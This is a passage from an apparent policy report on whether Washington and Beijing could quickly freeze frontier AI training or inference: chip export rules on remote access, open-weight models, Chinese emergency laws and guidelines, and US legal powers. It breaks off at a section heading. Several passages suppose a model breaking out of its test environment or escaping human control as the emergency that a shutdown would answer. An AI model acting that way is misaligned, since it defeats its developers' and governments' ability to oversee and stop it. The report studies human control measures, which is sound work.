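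The rule reversed part of a long-standing policy. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that export regulations did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new control works through the supply of chips. An exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. KIberblick translates this as about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. The control also covers several ways in which a company might try to avoid it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues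 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains:

- Data centers that share work as a single system count together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between them.
- The license requirement can apply when an operator starts using chips that it already has to serve Chinese customers above the threshold.
- Putting an American chip inside a foreign-made server does not exempt it.

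The same rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions".

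The threshold is low enough that a cluster far too small for frontier training could need a license. INF Tech's chips in Indonesia are about seven times the threshold if they are all B200s, and Tencent's Japanese deal is about 45 times the threshold.

### How much of a lever this gives Washington

Washington can put pressure on foreign operators that serve Chinese developers. An operator that depends on Nvidia for its next shipment has a strong reason to turn those developers away, even if they want to keep training. Beijing's main influence is over the developers themselves. It has no comparable hold over American training, apart from its control of supplies such as rare earths, and restricting those would affect future hardware but not machines already in use.

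If Moonshot loses all access to foreign computing power, it expects the gap between its major models to grow from about six months to twelve months or longer, according to people who spoke to Reuters for a story published in The Business Times. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027. Even in this worst case, Moonshot would still be training models. Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is also behind schedule, but one source attributed part of that delay to American companies' defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers.

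Some operators reacted within days. The chief executive of Liquid Compute, which publishes an index of chip rental prices, said that Asian data centers with capacity to rent were "trying to broker it into the US" (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*). The hourly rental price of a B300, a newer Blackwell chip, fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. This 7% fall could have other causes, and it does not show whether any Chinese developer lost its machines.

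A licensing rule can take effect within days but take months to stop existing work. By August 31, officials were considering limits on remote access, according to *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026). The rule took effect 80 days later, and existing services received another 90 days, for a total of 170. But the rule took effect only three days after its text was filed for public inspection, because an interim final rule can apply before the public has commented. If the text were ready in advance, Washington could probably impose a new license requirement within a week.

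That still would not switch anything off. Under BIS guidance from earlier in 2026, genuine data center operators could keep using their existing chips until further notice (Holland & Knight, 2026). To stop a Chinese training run within hours, American officials would do better to ask a company such as Oracle, if it controls the machines, to suspend the customer. But a customer could hide behind a shell company or divide its work among several providers, and BIS already struggles to enforce its controls on hardware.

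Tan argued that Washington should not use cloud controls too early because it could do so "only once". Threatening to cut off foreign computing power would give Washington a bargaining tool in a crisis, but carrying out the threat would encourage China to replace American chips and could provoke retaliation. Washington has now used part of that leverage. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures two days before the rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The warning is somewhat credible because Beijing responded to an expansion of export controls in 2025 by restricting rare earths, and the trade truce that followed ends on January 10, 2027.

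### American machines abroad

Most of the computing power that American companies own is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and Chinese production data that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. American companies own at least three-quarters of the world total, so even if they owned every chip in those other countries, less than a quarter of their computing power would be there. The true share must be lower because others own chips there too.

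The amount of computing power outside the United States could grow. American hyperscalers are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. A May 2025 agreement with the United Arab Emirates included plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and for imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*. The campus would have about five times the power that Colossus 2 now has for computing. Egan recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, where an American order could also reach it more easily.

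An order to an American parent company would reach the cloud accounts and models that the company controls, wherever the machines are. Staff in the United States could suspend a customer or withdraw a model remotely. But cutting the power at a site abroad would often fall to a local operator that has never dealt with Washington. By Garcia Herrero's count, only 16% of Southeast Asian data centers are self-built, and the rest are colocation sites, where one company owns the building and others install their machines. An order to the parent would not cover chips that foreign companies own, including any of the 500,000 a year that go to Emirati buyers.

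A host country might interfere with a shutdown by ordering a local subsidiary to keep serving hospitals or banks, or by forbidding it to obey a foreign instruction. The European Union's blocking statute of 1996 already forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran. It does not cover AI shutdowns, but other countries could adopt similar laws that do. A host country could also seize the machines and any model weights stored on them. These measures take longer than a remote command, which takes minutes, so they are probably a greater threat to a long freeze than to its first few hours.

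Some host governments will cooperate. In November 2026, Malaysia advised its data centers not to serve seven companies on US blacklists, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). One was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). But Malaysia gave advice rather than an order, and did so after the companies were blacklisted, so this is weak evidence of how fast a host would respond in an emergency.

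### Why open weights limit a freeze of inference

A large open-weight model can run on a single server. The size of a model depends on its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, and on how many bits the computer uses to store each one. For a model with a trillion parameters at four bits each:

1,000,000,000,000 × 4 bits = 4,000,000,000,000 bits

4,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 500 gigabytes

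A common type of AI server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total. With each parameter stored in four bits, the model fits on one server and leaves 140 gigabytes for the text it is processing. Four-bit storage can make a model slightly less accurate, but at eight bits this model would take up 1,000 gigabytes and need two servers.

| Model | Parameters | Size at four bits | Servers needed |
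|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's GLM-5.4 | 750 billion | 375 GB | 1 |
| The example above | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 1 |
| Z.ai's planned GLM-5.5 | about 3 trillion | 1,500 GB | 3 |

Better design can reduce the hardware needed for a given level of ability. Z.ai says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models with two to three trillion parameters, which would need two or three of these servers.

Controls aimed at training do little to stop inference. The November rule's threshold of about 750 H100s would fill 93 eight-chip servers, each of which could run its own copy of a trillion-parameter model. Inside China, the 1.5 million H20 chips that companies bought legally would fill about 187,000 servers of the same size. If a freeze reached 99% of them, about 1,870 would still be running, and each could answer requests or run agents.

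Chinese developers depend on open releases much more than the leading American ones do. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source* (Feng, 2026) reports that by July 2026, wider foreign use of Chinese open-weight models had prompted a debate in Silicon Valley about banning them. Beijing could order Moonshot to close its own service, but the order would not bind a company in Texas that runs a downloaded copy of its model. Washington would have to find that company before it could order it to stop.

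The most capable American models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are closed, so an order can stop nearly all their use unless someone has stolen the weights. But companies outside China also release open-weight models. In late October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4, The Next Web reported. Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on December 1, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). The November rule also removed an export-control category for AI model weights, which was part of an earlier regulation that BIS had never enforced.

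A freeze could still greatly reduce the use of an open model, because many customers rely on a few large hosting companies rather than running their own servers. If a popular model gave dangerous advice by accident, stopping those hosts might prevent most of the harm. A freeze would do much less against attackers, who need only one working copy and have good reason to run it privately.

### Which freezes keep their reach

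China could stop most frontier training by ordering developers to freeze it, because about eight companies do most of this work and they can stop their training runs at home and abroad. If Beijing shut down only the machines on its own territory, it would miss between a quarter and a third of the computing power that Chinese companies use, including some of the best chips. A freeze on inference would do little to stop the use of models already released, since copies can run on small servers inside China and in countries where Beijing has no authority.

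A training freeze would probably have higher reach in the United States, because five developers do most of the frontier work and most of their machines are on American soil. A freeze on closed models would also have high reach. American officials would have much the same trouble as Chinese officials in stopping open models, including Chinese models running on American servers. Stopping all inference in either country would require finding individual servers or shutting down so much computing that far more than AI would stop.

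### What trade and download data cannot show

Customs records show where a shipment was declared, not who uses the chips afterwards. A server in Johor counts as Malaysian even if ByteDance rents it full time. The records can also contradict each other. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not show who bought the chips or which buildings they are in now.

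Ownership and tenancy records are also incomplete. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of live data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China, but the figure would rise to 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese. Both figures include ordinary data centers, so they are a poor measure of AI computing power.

Download counts are even less useful for planning a freeze of inference, because they do not show how many copies are running or where. A company can download a model once and install it on a thousand servers, and people can pass copies to each other without using the original website. Counts can also include repeat downloads and copies that are never run.

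## What Chinese law and emergency plans allow

Chinese officials have broad legal powers to close premises, restrict the use of equipment, cut network connections and suspend online services, but none of the country's main laws, plans or standards mentions shutting down AI computing power. An order to halt a training run would have to rely on powers written for other emergencies, or on the Communist Party's authority over officials and companies, much of which does not depend on published law.

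The table lists the main texts in order of legal force. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, passed the Emergency Response Law and the Cybersecurity Law. The Interim Measures are a regulation that seven government agencies issued together. The National Emergency Response Plan carries political weight because the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued it jointly, but it is not legislation.

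| Text | Who may act | Trigger | Against whom | Does it cover training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law (revised 2024) | Governments from county level up to the State Council | A sudden event that causes or may cause serious harm to society | Any organisation or person | Probably, though it does not mention AI |
| Cybersecurity Law (amended 2025) | The State Council, for network restrictions | A threat to national security or public order | Network communications in a specified area | Only indirectly |
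| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | The cyberspace regulator and other agencies | A breach of the rules | Companies offering generative AI to the public in China | Not if the model stays in-house |
| National Emergency Response Plan (2025) | Party and government bodies | An emergency under the plan | Mainly officials, who receive tasks | No separate provision |

### Closing premises and cutting power

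The NPC Standing Committee's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024) covers four kinds of emergency: natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and "social security incidents", which in Chinese law means threats to public order such as riots or terrorist attacks. AI emergencies are not a separate category, so officials would first have to decide which of the four applied.

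That choice affects what officials can do. After an accident, a government can restrict the use of equipment, close premises and stop business activities that might make the harm worse. After a social security (public-order) incident, it can take control of buildings, equipment and the electricity supply within a specified area. The accident powers seem better suited to a training run that has gone wrong, and the public-order powers to an attack by people using a finished model. Officials could use either set to stop a data center. Because the law also covers events that "may cause" serious harm, they would not have to wait for damage.

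Governments can also requisition equipment, facilities and premises for emergency rescue. This power was in the 2007 version of the law, reproduced in China Daily's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019), and the revision kept it. Requisition is meant to put machines to use, so it is an awkward basis for a freeze, but it could let officials take over a data center whose operator refused to cooperate.

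A county government normally handles an emergency on its own territory. When an emergency crosses a boundary, the government above both places becomes responsible, so the State Council would handle one involving a model running in several provinces. According to Huanqiu's *New Rules That Will Affect Our Lives From November*, a government can also set up a temporary command body whose orders have the same legal force as its own. Officials from several agencies could therefore issue a single order, and a company would have little ground to object that it came from the wrong ministry.

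### Cutting the network

A new article on AI in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure and to "strengthen risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision" (translation by Cowhig, 2026, in *2026: Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence*). The article sets a policy direction but gives no agency the power to stop an AI system.

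The law's older emergency power lets the State Council order or approve temporary limits on network communications in a specified area to protect national security and public order during a major social security incident. Such limits would work well against a model that people use over the internet, because they would cut it off from its users, but they would work poorly against training. The chips in a single data center exchange data over the building's own network, so a training run could continue while the outside connection was down, and engineers who normally control the run from another city would be unable to stop it.

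Under a narrower power, authorities can also require a network operator to take technical measures after a cybersecurity incident to keep the harm from spreading. The term is broad in Chinese law and would include most AI developers and data centers. If an AI agent were attacking other companies' systems, regulators would probably use this power first.

Separate reporting rules, in force since November 2025, give most network operators up to four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial cyberspace office. For the most serious incidents, the provincial office then has another hour to notify national officials, who could therefore lawfully learn of such an incident up to five hours after a private developer recognises it. Operators of critical infrastructure have only one hour to make their first report. None of these deadlines requires anyone to stop a machine.

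### Rules for public AI services

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has the clearest power to suspend an AI service. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China. Under them, the responsible agency can order a company to suspend the service if it refuses to correct a breach or the breach is serious.

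The CAC also knows many of the companies it would need to contact. According to Zhang and colleagues, providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. An official who wanted to withdraw a popular chatbot could start with its registration file.

The same regulation explicitly exempts companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. It therefore does not cover an unreleased model still in training, even if that model is more dangerous than anything on the market. It also does not cover a service that a Chinese company offers only to customers abroad.

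One national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), sets conditions for the data that companies use to train models for public services, but it contains no procedure for halting a training run. It is a recommended standard, and CSET, which translated it, doubts that the government can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing so hard and replacing their models so quickly.

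The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 brought AI into general disaster planning. According to Zhang and colleagues, it lists AI security incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". They take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The listing gives officials a reason to watch and prepare for AI emergencies, but it is weaker evidence that they know how to stop one, since monitoring is a different task from ordering a company to shut down.

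### The 2025 guidelines for AI emergencies

China's most detailed instructions for an AI emergency come from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. In September 2025 it adopted guidelines for responding to security incidents in generative AI services. The guidelines are for the companies that provide these services and the agencies that handle incidents.

Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) explains that TC260 took its incident categories from a general cybersecurity standard. The ten categories are malware, network attacks, data security, information content, equipment failure, improper operation, security weaknesses, abnormal behaviour, force majeure and "other". None is specifically for a model escaping its developer's control, so a response team would probably have to record such an escape as a network attack, abnormal behaviour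 or "other".

The team then grades the incident by the importance of the affected service and data, the business losses and the harm to society, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). The December 2024 draft called the four levels particularly severe, severe, moderate and general, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security*.

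A company following the guidelines would go through four phases, which Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* describes:

1. **Preparedness.** The company sets up a response team, writes a plan for each type and level of incident, and holds drills.
2. **Monitoring and early warning.** It analyses data from the service and sets up automatic alerts.
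3. **Response.** The team assesses the incident, activates a plan, investigates, deals with the problem, restores the service and tests it.
4. **Review and improvement.** The company evaluates what happened and runs further simulations.

Incidents at Level 3 and above require immediate reporting, while less serious ones need only routine reporting. If Level 1 is the most serious, as in the draft, only the mildest incidents qualify for routine reporting.

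The draft's possible responses included adjusting the system and suspending the service (Werner, 2024, *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI*). In one of its examples, an AI system produced misleading medical information and the provider had to stop it from spreading. Published summaries of the final guidelines mention no deadline for taking a service offline, so "immediate" seems to apply to reporting and not necessarily to the shutdown.

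The guidelines are not binding. TC260 describes its practice guides as technical documents that offer guidance, in the preface to its *Cybersecurity Standards Practice Guide: Artificial Intelligence Application Security Guidelines* (2026). A regulator enforcing a binding rule could still count a company's failure to follow the guidelines against the company. The guidelines also appear to focus mainly on ordinary misuse and harmful content. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) classes them as a content control standard, although they also cover cyberattacks.

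### AI agents and the call for a new system

In 2026 Chinese regulators began to focus on AI agents, which can cause harm without a user asking for it. Their first major case was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments early in the year. The national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Zhang and colleagues report that central regulators restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. A state-backed industry alliance separately advised organisations to monitor agents in real time and to "shut down, handle, trace, and rectify any risks".

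The OpenClaw restrictions show that Beijing can act against AI software without a new law. But in this case it only asked state-owned and state-run organisations to limit their use of one program. The restrictions did not remove OpenClaw from private companies or affect the data centers that ran its models.

In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. Developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block improper behaviour and to recover from it, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk and give users the final say over an agent's decisions. They come closer than the 2023 rules to providing a way to shut down an AI system, although the company that built the agent would be the one to stop it.

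Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, called in September for a comprehensive system to control AI risks. He wanted a supervision platform to provide early warnings, closer coordination among government departments, and faster work on laws covering AI research, development and use, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Such a platform could help detect problems sooner. Chen also acknowledged that AI was developing faster than existing laws. His call for closer coordination suggests that he finds the present arrangements inadequate.

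Much of the minister's article concerned foreign threats. Chen named American models that could find weaknesses in China's critical infrastructure, and hostile groups using AI to spread political rumours. Shutting down Chinese data centers would not stop an American model, so some of the emergencies that worry the ministry do not call for a domestic shutdown. Sun Xiaobo, a foreign ministry official, told a UN meeting in August that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. Research is an early stage of lawmaking, so any shutdown power in such a law could be years away.

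### From the leadership to the machine room

If a private Chinese developer discovered that a model in training was trying to break out of its test environment, the response could plausibly start with a report from the company to the provincial cyberspace office, which would inform the CAC. The CAC also serves as the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, so it has a direct route to the top leadership. The leaders would decide what to do, and ministries would pass the order to the developer and perhaps the owner of the machines.

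Parts of this route appear in published texts, but others are only likely.

| Link | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Party leadership to the State Council | The Emergency Response Law places emergency work under Party leadership | Documented in general, inferred for AI |
| State Council to network providers | Cybersecurity Law | Documented for limits on communications |
| CAC to a public AI service | Interim Measures | Documented for suspending the service |
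| National data security mechanism to MIIT and then to companies | Data Security Law and MIIT's emergency plan | Documented for data incidents |
| Ministry of Public Security to a developer or data center | Police and cybersecurity powers | Inferred for an AI shutdown |
| National Data Administration to data centers | Its planning role in the national computing network | Inferred |
| MIIT or the state-assets commission to a state telecom carrier | Regulation and ownership | Authority documented, shutdown order inferred |

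The best-documented chain of command from China's central leadership to a company is for data security incidents. MIIT's *Emergency Plan for Data Security Incidents in the Field of Industry and Information Technology (Trial)* puts a leading group inside the ministry in charge of these incidents, under a national coordination mechanism. By law, that mechanism answers to the Party's central national security body. The plan covers data that has been altered, destroyed, leaked or obtained illegally, so it might apply to the theft of a model's weights, but it would not apply to a dangerous training run with no data breach.

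For the two most serious warning levels, a draft of the plan required a 24-hour rota and required companies and local regulators to notify MIIT within ten minutes, DT Next reported. The draft shows that Chinese regulators have considered deadlines in minutes for a digital emergency, but this one applied only to notification.

The roles of the police and the National Data Administration are less clear. The police could enter a site and seize equipment if a company refused an order. The data administration helps plan the national computing network, so it may know which data centers are large and busy, but no published emergency plan gives it a role in switching them off. Zhang and colleagues list measures that China's response system could include, among them suspending access to dangerous models and to the hardware that a runaway model needs. These measures are still proposals, which is further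 evidence that China has no public procedure for shutting down computing power.

### Party committees and state ownership

A Chinese leader need not rely on any of these texts. *Techno-Federalism* (Wu, 2025) describes how the Party has cells in the companies it considers strategically important and can push them to follow national policy. Wu calls this "state corporatism", a system in which companies, professional bodies and research institutes depend on the state and make decisions under its guidance. An official could reach senior managers through a Party committee before anyone had drafted a legal order.

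State ownership gives the government another way to get companies to comply. The Party chooses the top executives of the three state telecom carriers, so those executives have a strong career incentive to obey quickly. The state also has influence at private companies, though it is less direct. In 2021, for example, a state-backed fund took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its directors.

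These channels could deliver an order considerably faster, but a Party secretary still needs an engineer with access to the right account to end a training job, and that engineer will often work for a private developer.

Published law is a poor guide to what the Party has prepared, because the Party often works through internal documents, closed meetings and telephone calls. It may have a confidential plan for shutting down AI data centers, with contact lists and assigned officials, or it may have no such plan. A confidential plan would let China stop them faster than its published texts suggest, but only if the people who had to carry it out knew about it and had practised.

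### Would the order move quickly?

The argument that China could stop AI quickly rests on its single source of political authority. Once the top leadership has decided, ministries, provinces and state carriers have no independent authority to refuse. The Emergency Response Law calls for a "centralised and unified" leadership system that brings together Party committees, government departments and the armed forces.

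A lawsuit would probably not delay the order. Under the Administrative Litigation Law, a government order normally stays in force while a company challenges it. A judge may suspend an order that would cause irreparable loss if the suspension would not harm the public interest. Chinese courts work under Party leadership, so a judge would have little reason to grant a suspension in a national emergency.

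Companies are also used to taking instructions from the CAC. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that cyberspace authorities acted against more than 2,400 websites and apps and 49,000 accounts in a 2026 campaign against AI misuse. ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu tightened their chatbots' content checks. The regulator plainly has working contacts at the main AI services. But this was a long campaign about content, so the figures are weak evidence of how fast one company could halt a training run.

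Those who doubt that China would act quickly point to the number of agencies involved. Seven agencies, including the education ministry and the broadcasting regulator, issued the Interim Measures. TC260 and the national computer emergency team publish frameworks on AI safety. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that MIIT has started building its own safety benchmark for large models. In an unrehearsed emergency, the agencies might first have to decide who was in charge. A command body could solve this problem, but someone would have to set it up.

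Local governments have their own interests. Wu argues that China's AI governance is less centralised than outsiders tend to assume, because local officials carry out national policy and companies exploit differences between regions. Even in the CAC's campaign, Beijing told platforms to improve their filters while Shanghai pushed for internal audits. A city that has spent heavily on a data center may also be reluctant to report a problem that could close it. The national government has a similar conflict. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) explains that its "AI Plus" program is spreading AI through industry, public services and research. A broad freeze would become more disruptive as the program expands.

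Companies also have some influence over the rules. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and a ByteDance cloud subsidiary helped draft TC260's 2026 guidelines on using AI safely. Their engineers' knowledge probably makes the guidelines more practical, but the companies have little reason to volunteer for a procedure that would shut down their own machines.

The delay with the clearest precedent comes from officials who wait for instructions or hide bad news. In January 2020, Wuhan's mayor said the city could release information about the new coronavirus only after receiving authorisation. Lawmakers later revised the Emergency Response Law as part of a legislative plan to repair weaknesses that Covid-19 had exposed, according to NPC Observer's *June 2024* (2024). The NPC Standing Committee's *Explanation of the Revision of the Emergency Response Law* (2024) acknowledges that flaws in the reporting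 system had delayed information and made it less accurate as it passed up and down the hierarchy.

China Daily notes that the revised law prohibits officials from delaying, falsifying or concealing reports. The law also increases penalties for authorities that respond poorly, according to Reuters' *China tightens disaster laws, enhances information control* (2024). Heavier penalties may not speed up decisions, though. Officials who could lose their posts for missing an emergency have a reason to report it, but if they could also lose them for shutting down a major company by mistake, they have a reason to wait for written orders.

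Most of Wu's evidence about fragmentation concerns how China makes and enforces policy in normal times, when provinces and companies have room to bargain. They would have much less room after a direct order from the top leadership. The slow reporting that the 2020 outbreak exposed is a more serious problem for a freeze because it happens before the leaders know they have a decision to make. China's political system would therefore probably save the most time in transmitting an order, but it could lose more time than it saved if a frightened local official or company withheld the first warning for a day.

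## What existing American law allows

American officials would also have to rely on laws written for other purposes to stop AI. Unlike a Chinese company, an American one can ask an independent judge whether any statute authorised a shutdown order. Congress has given the executive branch strong emergency powers over private business, but it can use most of them only to make a company supply something or to restrict its dealings with foreigners. None clearly lets an official order an American company to stop running its own computers in the United States.

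The table compares six powers that officials might try.

| Power | Trigger | Who acts | What the order can do | Fit for a domestic AI company | When it could bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | A finding that the order promotes national defense | President, through agencies | Put government work first; allocate materials, services and facilities | Arguable, untested | On receipt |
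| Section 202(c), Federal Power Act | War or an electricity emergency | Energy Secretary | Require power plants and grids to generate or deliver electricity | Poor | Same day |
| Export controls | A decision that an export needs a license | Commerce Department | Forbid unlicensed exports | Good for foreign users, poor for training | On receipt |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | President, through agencies | Block dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Poor for a purely domestic accident | On signature |
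| 47 U.S.C. 606 | For wire networks, war or a threat of war | President | Close communications facilities | Possible in wartime, untested | After a proclamation |
| Court injunction | Evidence of lawbreaking and urgent harm | Federal judge, at the government's request | Stop the unlawful conduct | Good if someone is breaking a law | Hours to days |

### Powers meant to increase supply

The Defense Production Act, passed in the first months of the Korean War, lets the President make companies fill defense orders before all others and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. Recent presidents have used it to increase supplies of medical equipment, minerals and energy. In October 2026 the Trump administration turned to it to raise refineries' fuel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

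Officials could try to use the act to impose a freeze in two ways. They could place so many priority orders for computing that a developer had no chips left for its training run, although the government would need enough real work to use that computing. Or they could use the act's allocation power. Commerce Department regulations allow an allocation order to forbid an action or cap how much of a service or facility goes to a particular use, so in theory the department could set the cap for frontier training at zero.

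The second route would be a new use of a power that agencies have rarely exercised since the Cold War. Government lawyers would have to argue that leaving chips idle promotes national defense. That argument is reasonable if a model threatens the power grid, but the act also restricts the use of allocation to control the general civilian market for a material. A judge might decide that Congress meant the power for directing scarce goods to the military, not for banning a civilian activity.

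The original act also let the government requisition property, a more direct power that might have allowed officials to take over a data center and switch it off. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

The rest of the act needs regular renewal. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that it lapsed in October and November 2025 and that Congress later extended most of it to September 30, 2026. An August draft of a stopgap spending law from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included another extension, and neighbouring provisions ran until December 11. President Trump signed the final law in early September. The October fuel plan suggests that the act is still in force, but it may be due to expire again within days. During a lapse, agencies cannot place new priority contracts,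 but existing ones continue, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act fits a freeze even less well. During a war or an electricity emergency, it lets the Energy Secretary order the generation, delivery or transmission of power and temporary connections between grids. The secretary can act without notice or a hearing, so an order can take effect within hours. But all the actions it lists are ways to supply electricity. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Department used the section to let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centers, which officials would need to turn off in a shutdown.

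A newer part of the same act, section 215A, would be more useful against an AI system attacking the grid. After the President identifies a "grid security emergency", which can include a cyberattack, the Energy Secretary can order emergency measures from owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure. A data center connected to that infrastructure might count as a user. But the measures must protect or restore the grid, so this power would not help against an AI system attacking banks or hospitals.

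Congress wrote these laws because it feared shortages, which still worry many people who work on AI policy. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls "continuity of compute" a national security priority and proposes more backup capacity. It also points out that data centers have no critical infrastructure designation of their own, so no federal agency is responsible for leading a national response to a disruption. In a freeze, the White House would have to choose a lead agency as well as a legal basis.

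The mismatch of purpose matters more than it would have a decade ago. In 2024 the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. It also expects clear permission from Congress when an agency claims a power of vast economic and political importance, and an order to halt the largest AI companies would surely qualify. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the court's rulings have left Washington little room to regulate open-weight models.

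### Export controls

Export controls are the only one of these powers that the government has used to take an AI model off the market. The Commerce Department can require a license for a particular export by sending the company a confidential "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Officials had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but the June 2026 letter to Anthropic was unprecedented in its breadth, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

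To defend the June letter, the government would have to show that using a model remotely is an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The rule applies to the "release" of technology or source code. A customer of Anthropic sends in a question and receives an answer, and never sees the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it "a considerable stretch" to call this a release, and gives several reasons:

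- The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release.
- The department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls.
- The deemed-export rule excludes the machine-readable form of software, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from it.

The third point answers a likely government argument that access to a model gives away its technology, because a foreign rival can use distillation to train its own model on the answers. If the chance of reconstructing source code does not bring ordinary software under the rule, it is hard to see why the chance of copying a model's abilities should bring AI models under it.

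Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is somewhat more favorable to the government and calls its legal framework at least plausible on its face. An answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. But that theory supports blocking dangerous answers more easily than blocking a whole model, and the letter named the models themselves. Rozenshtein also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

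Even on a generous reading, this power would do little to stop training. An American company that trains a model in Tennessee for its own use exports nothing. A letter could still require a license before foreign employees handled the weights, since the weights are the technology itself. This would slow the work, because many researchers at American laboratories are foreign citizens, but their American colleagues could continue it. Rozenshtein warns that such a letter might also exclude people the company needed to fix the problem.

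These letters are hard to challenge because section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies usually use to sue federal agencies. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. One customer sued over the June letter on June 23, but access to the models was back by July 1.

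### Sanctions and economic emergencies

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the basis for most American sanctions. The President must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. The government can then prohibit transactions and block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

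The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would suit a case in which foreign attackers rented American machines to run a model well. American sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. But an American model that escaped from a test in an American data center would be a domestic threat. Lawyers might cite the developer's foreign investors or customers to establish a foreign interest, though they would still have to show that the threat came largely from abroad.

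The act also bars the President from restricting "informational materials", a category written with books and films in mind that may include AI models or their answers. In September 2020, a federal judge relied partly on this limit to block a ban on downloads of the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. Because of this limit, the Harvard Law Review essay describes IEEPA as an even weaker basis for the June order than export controls.

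### Closing communications facilities

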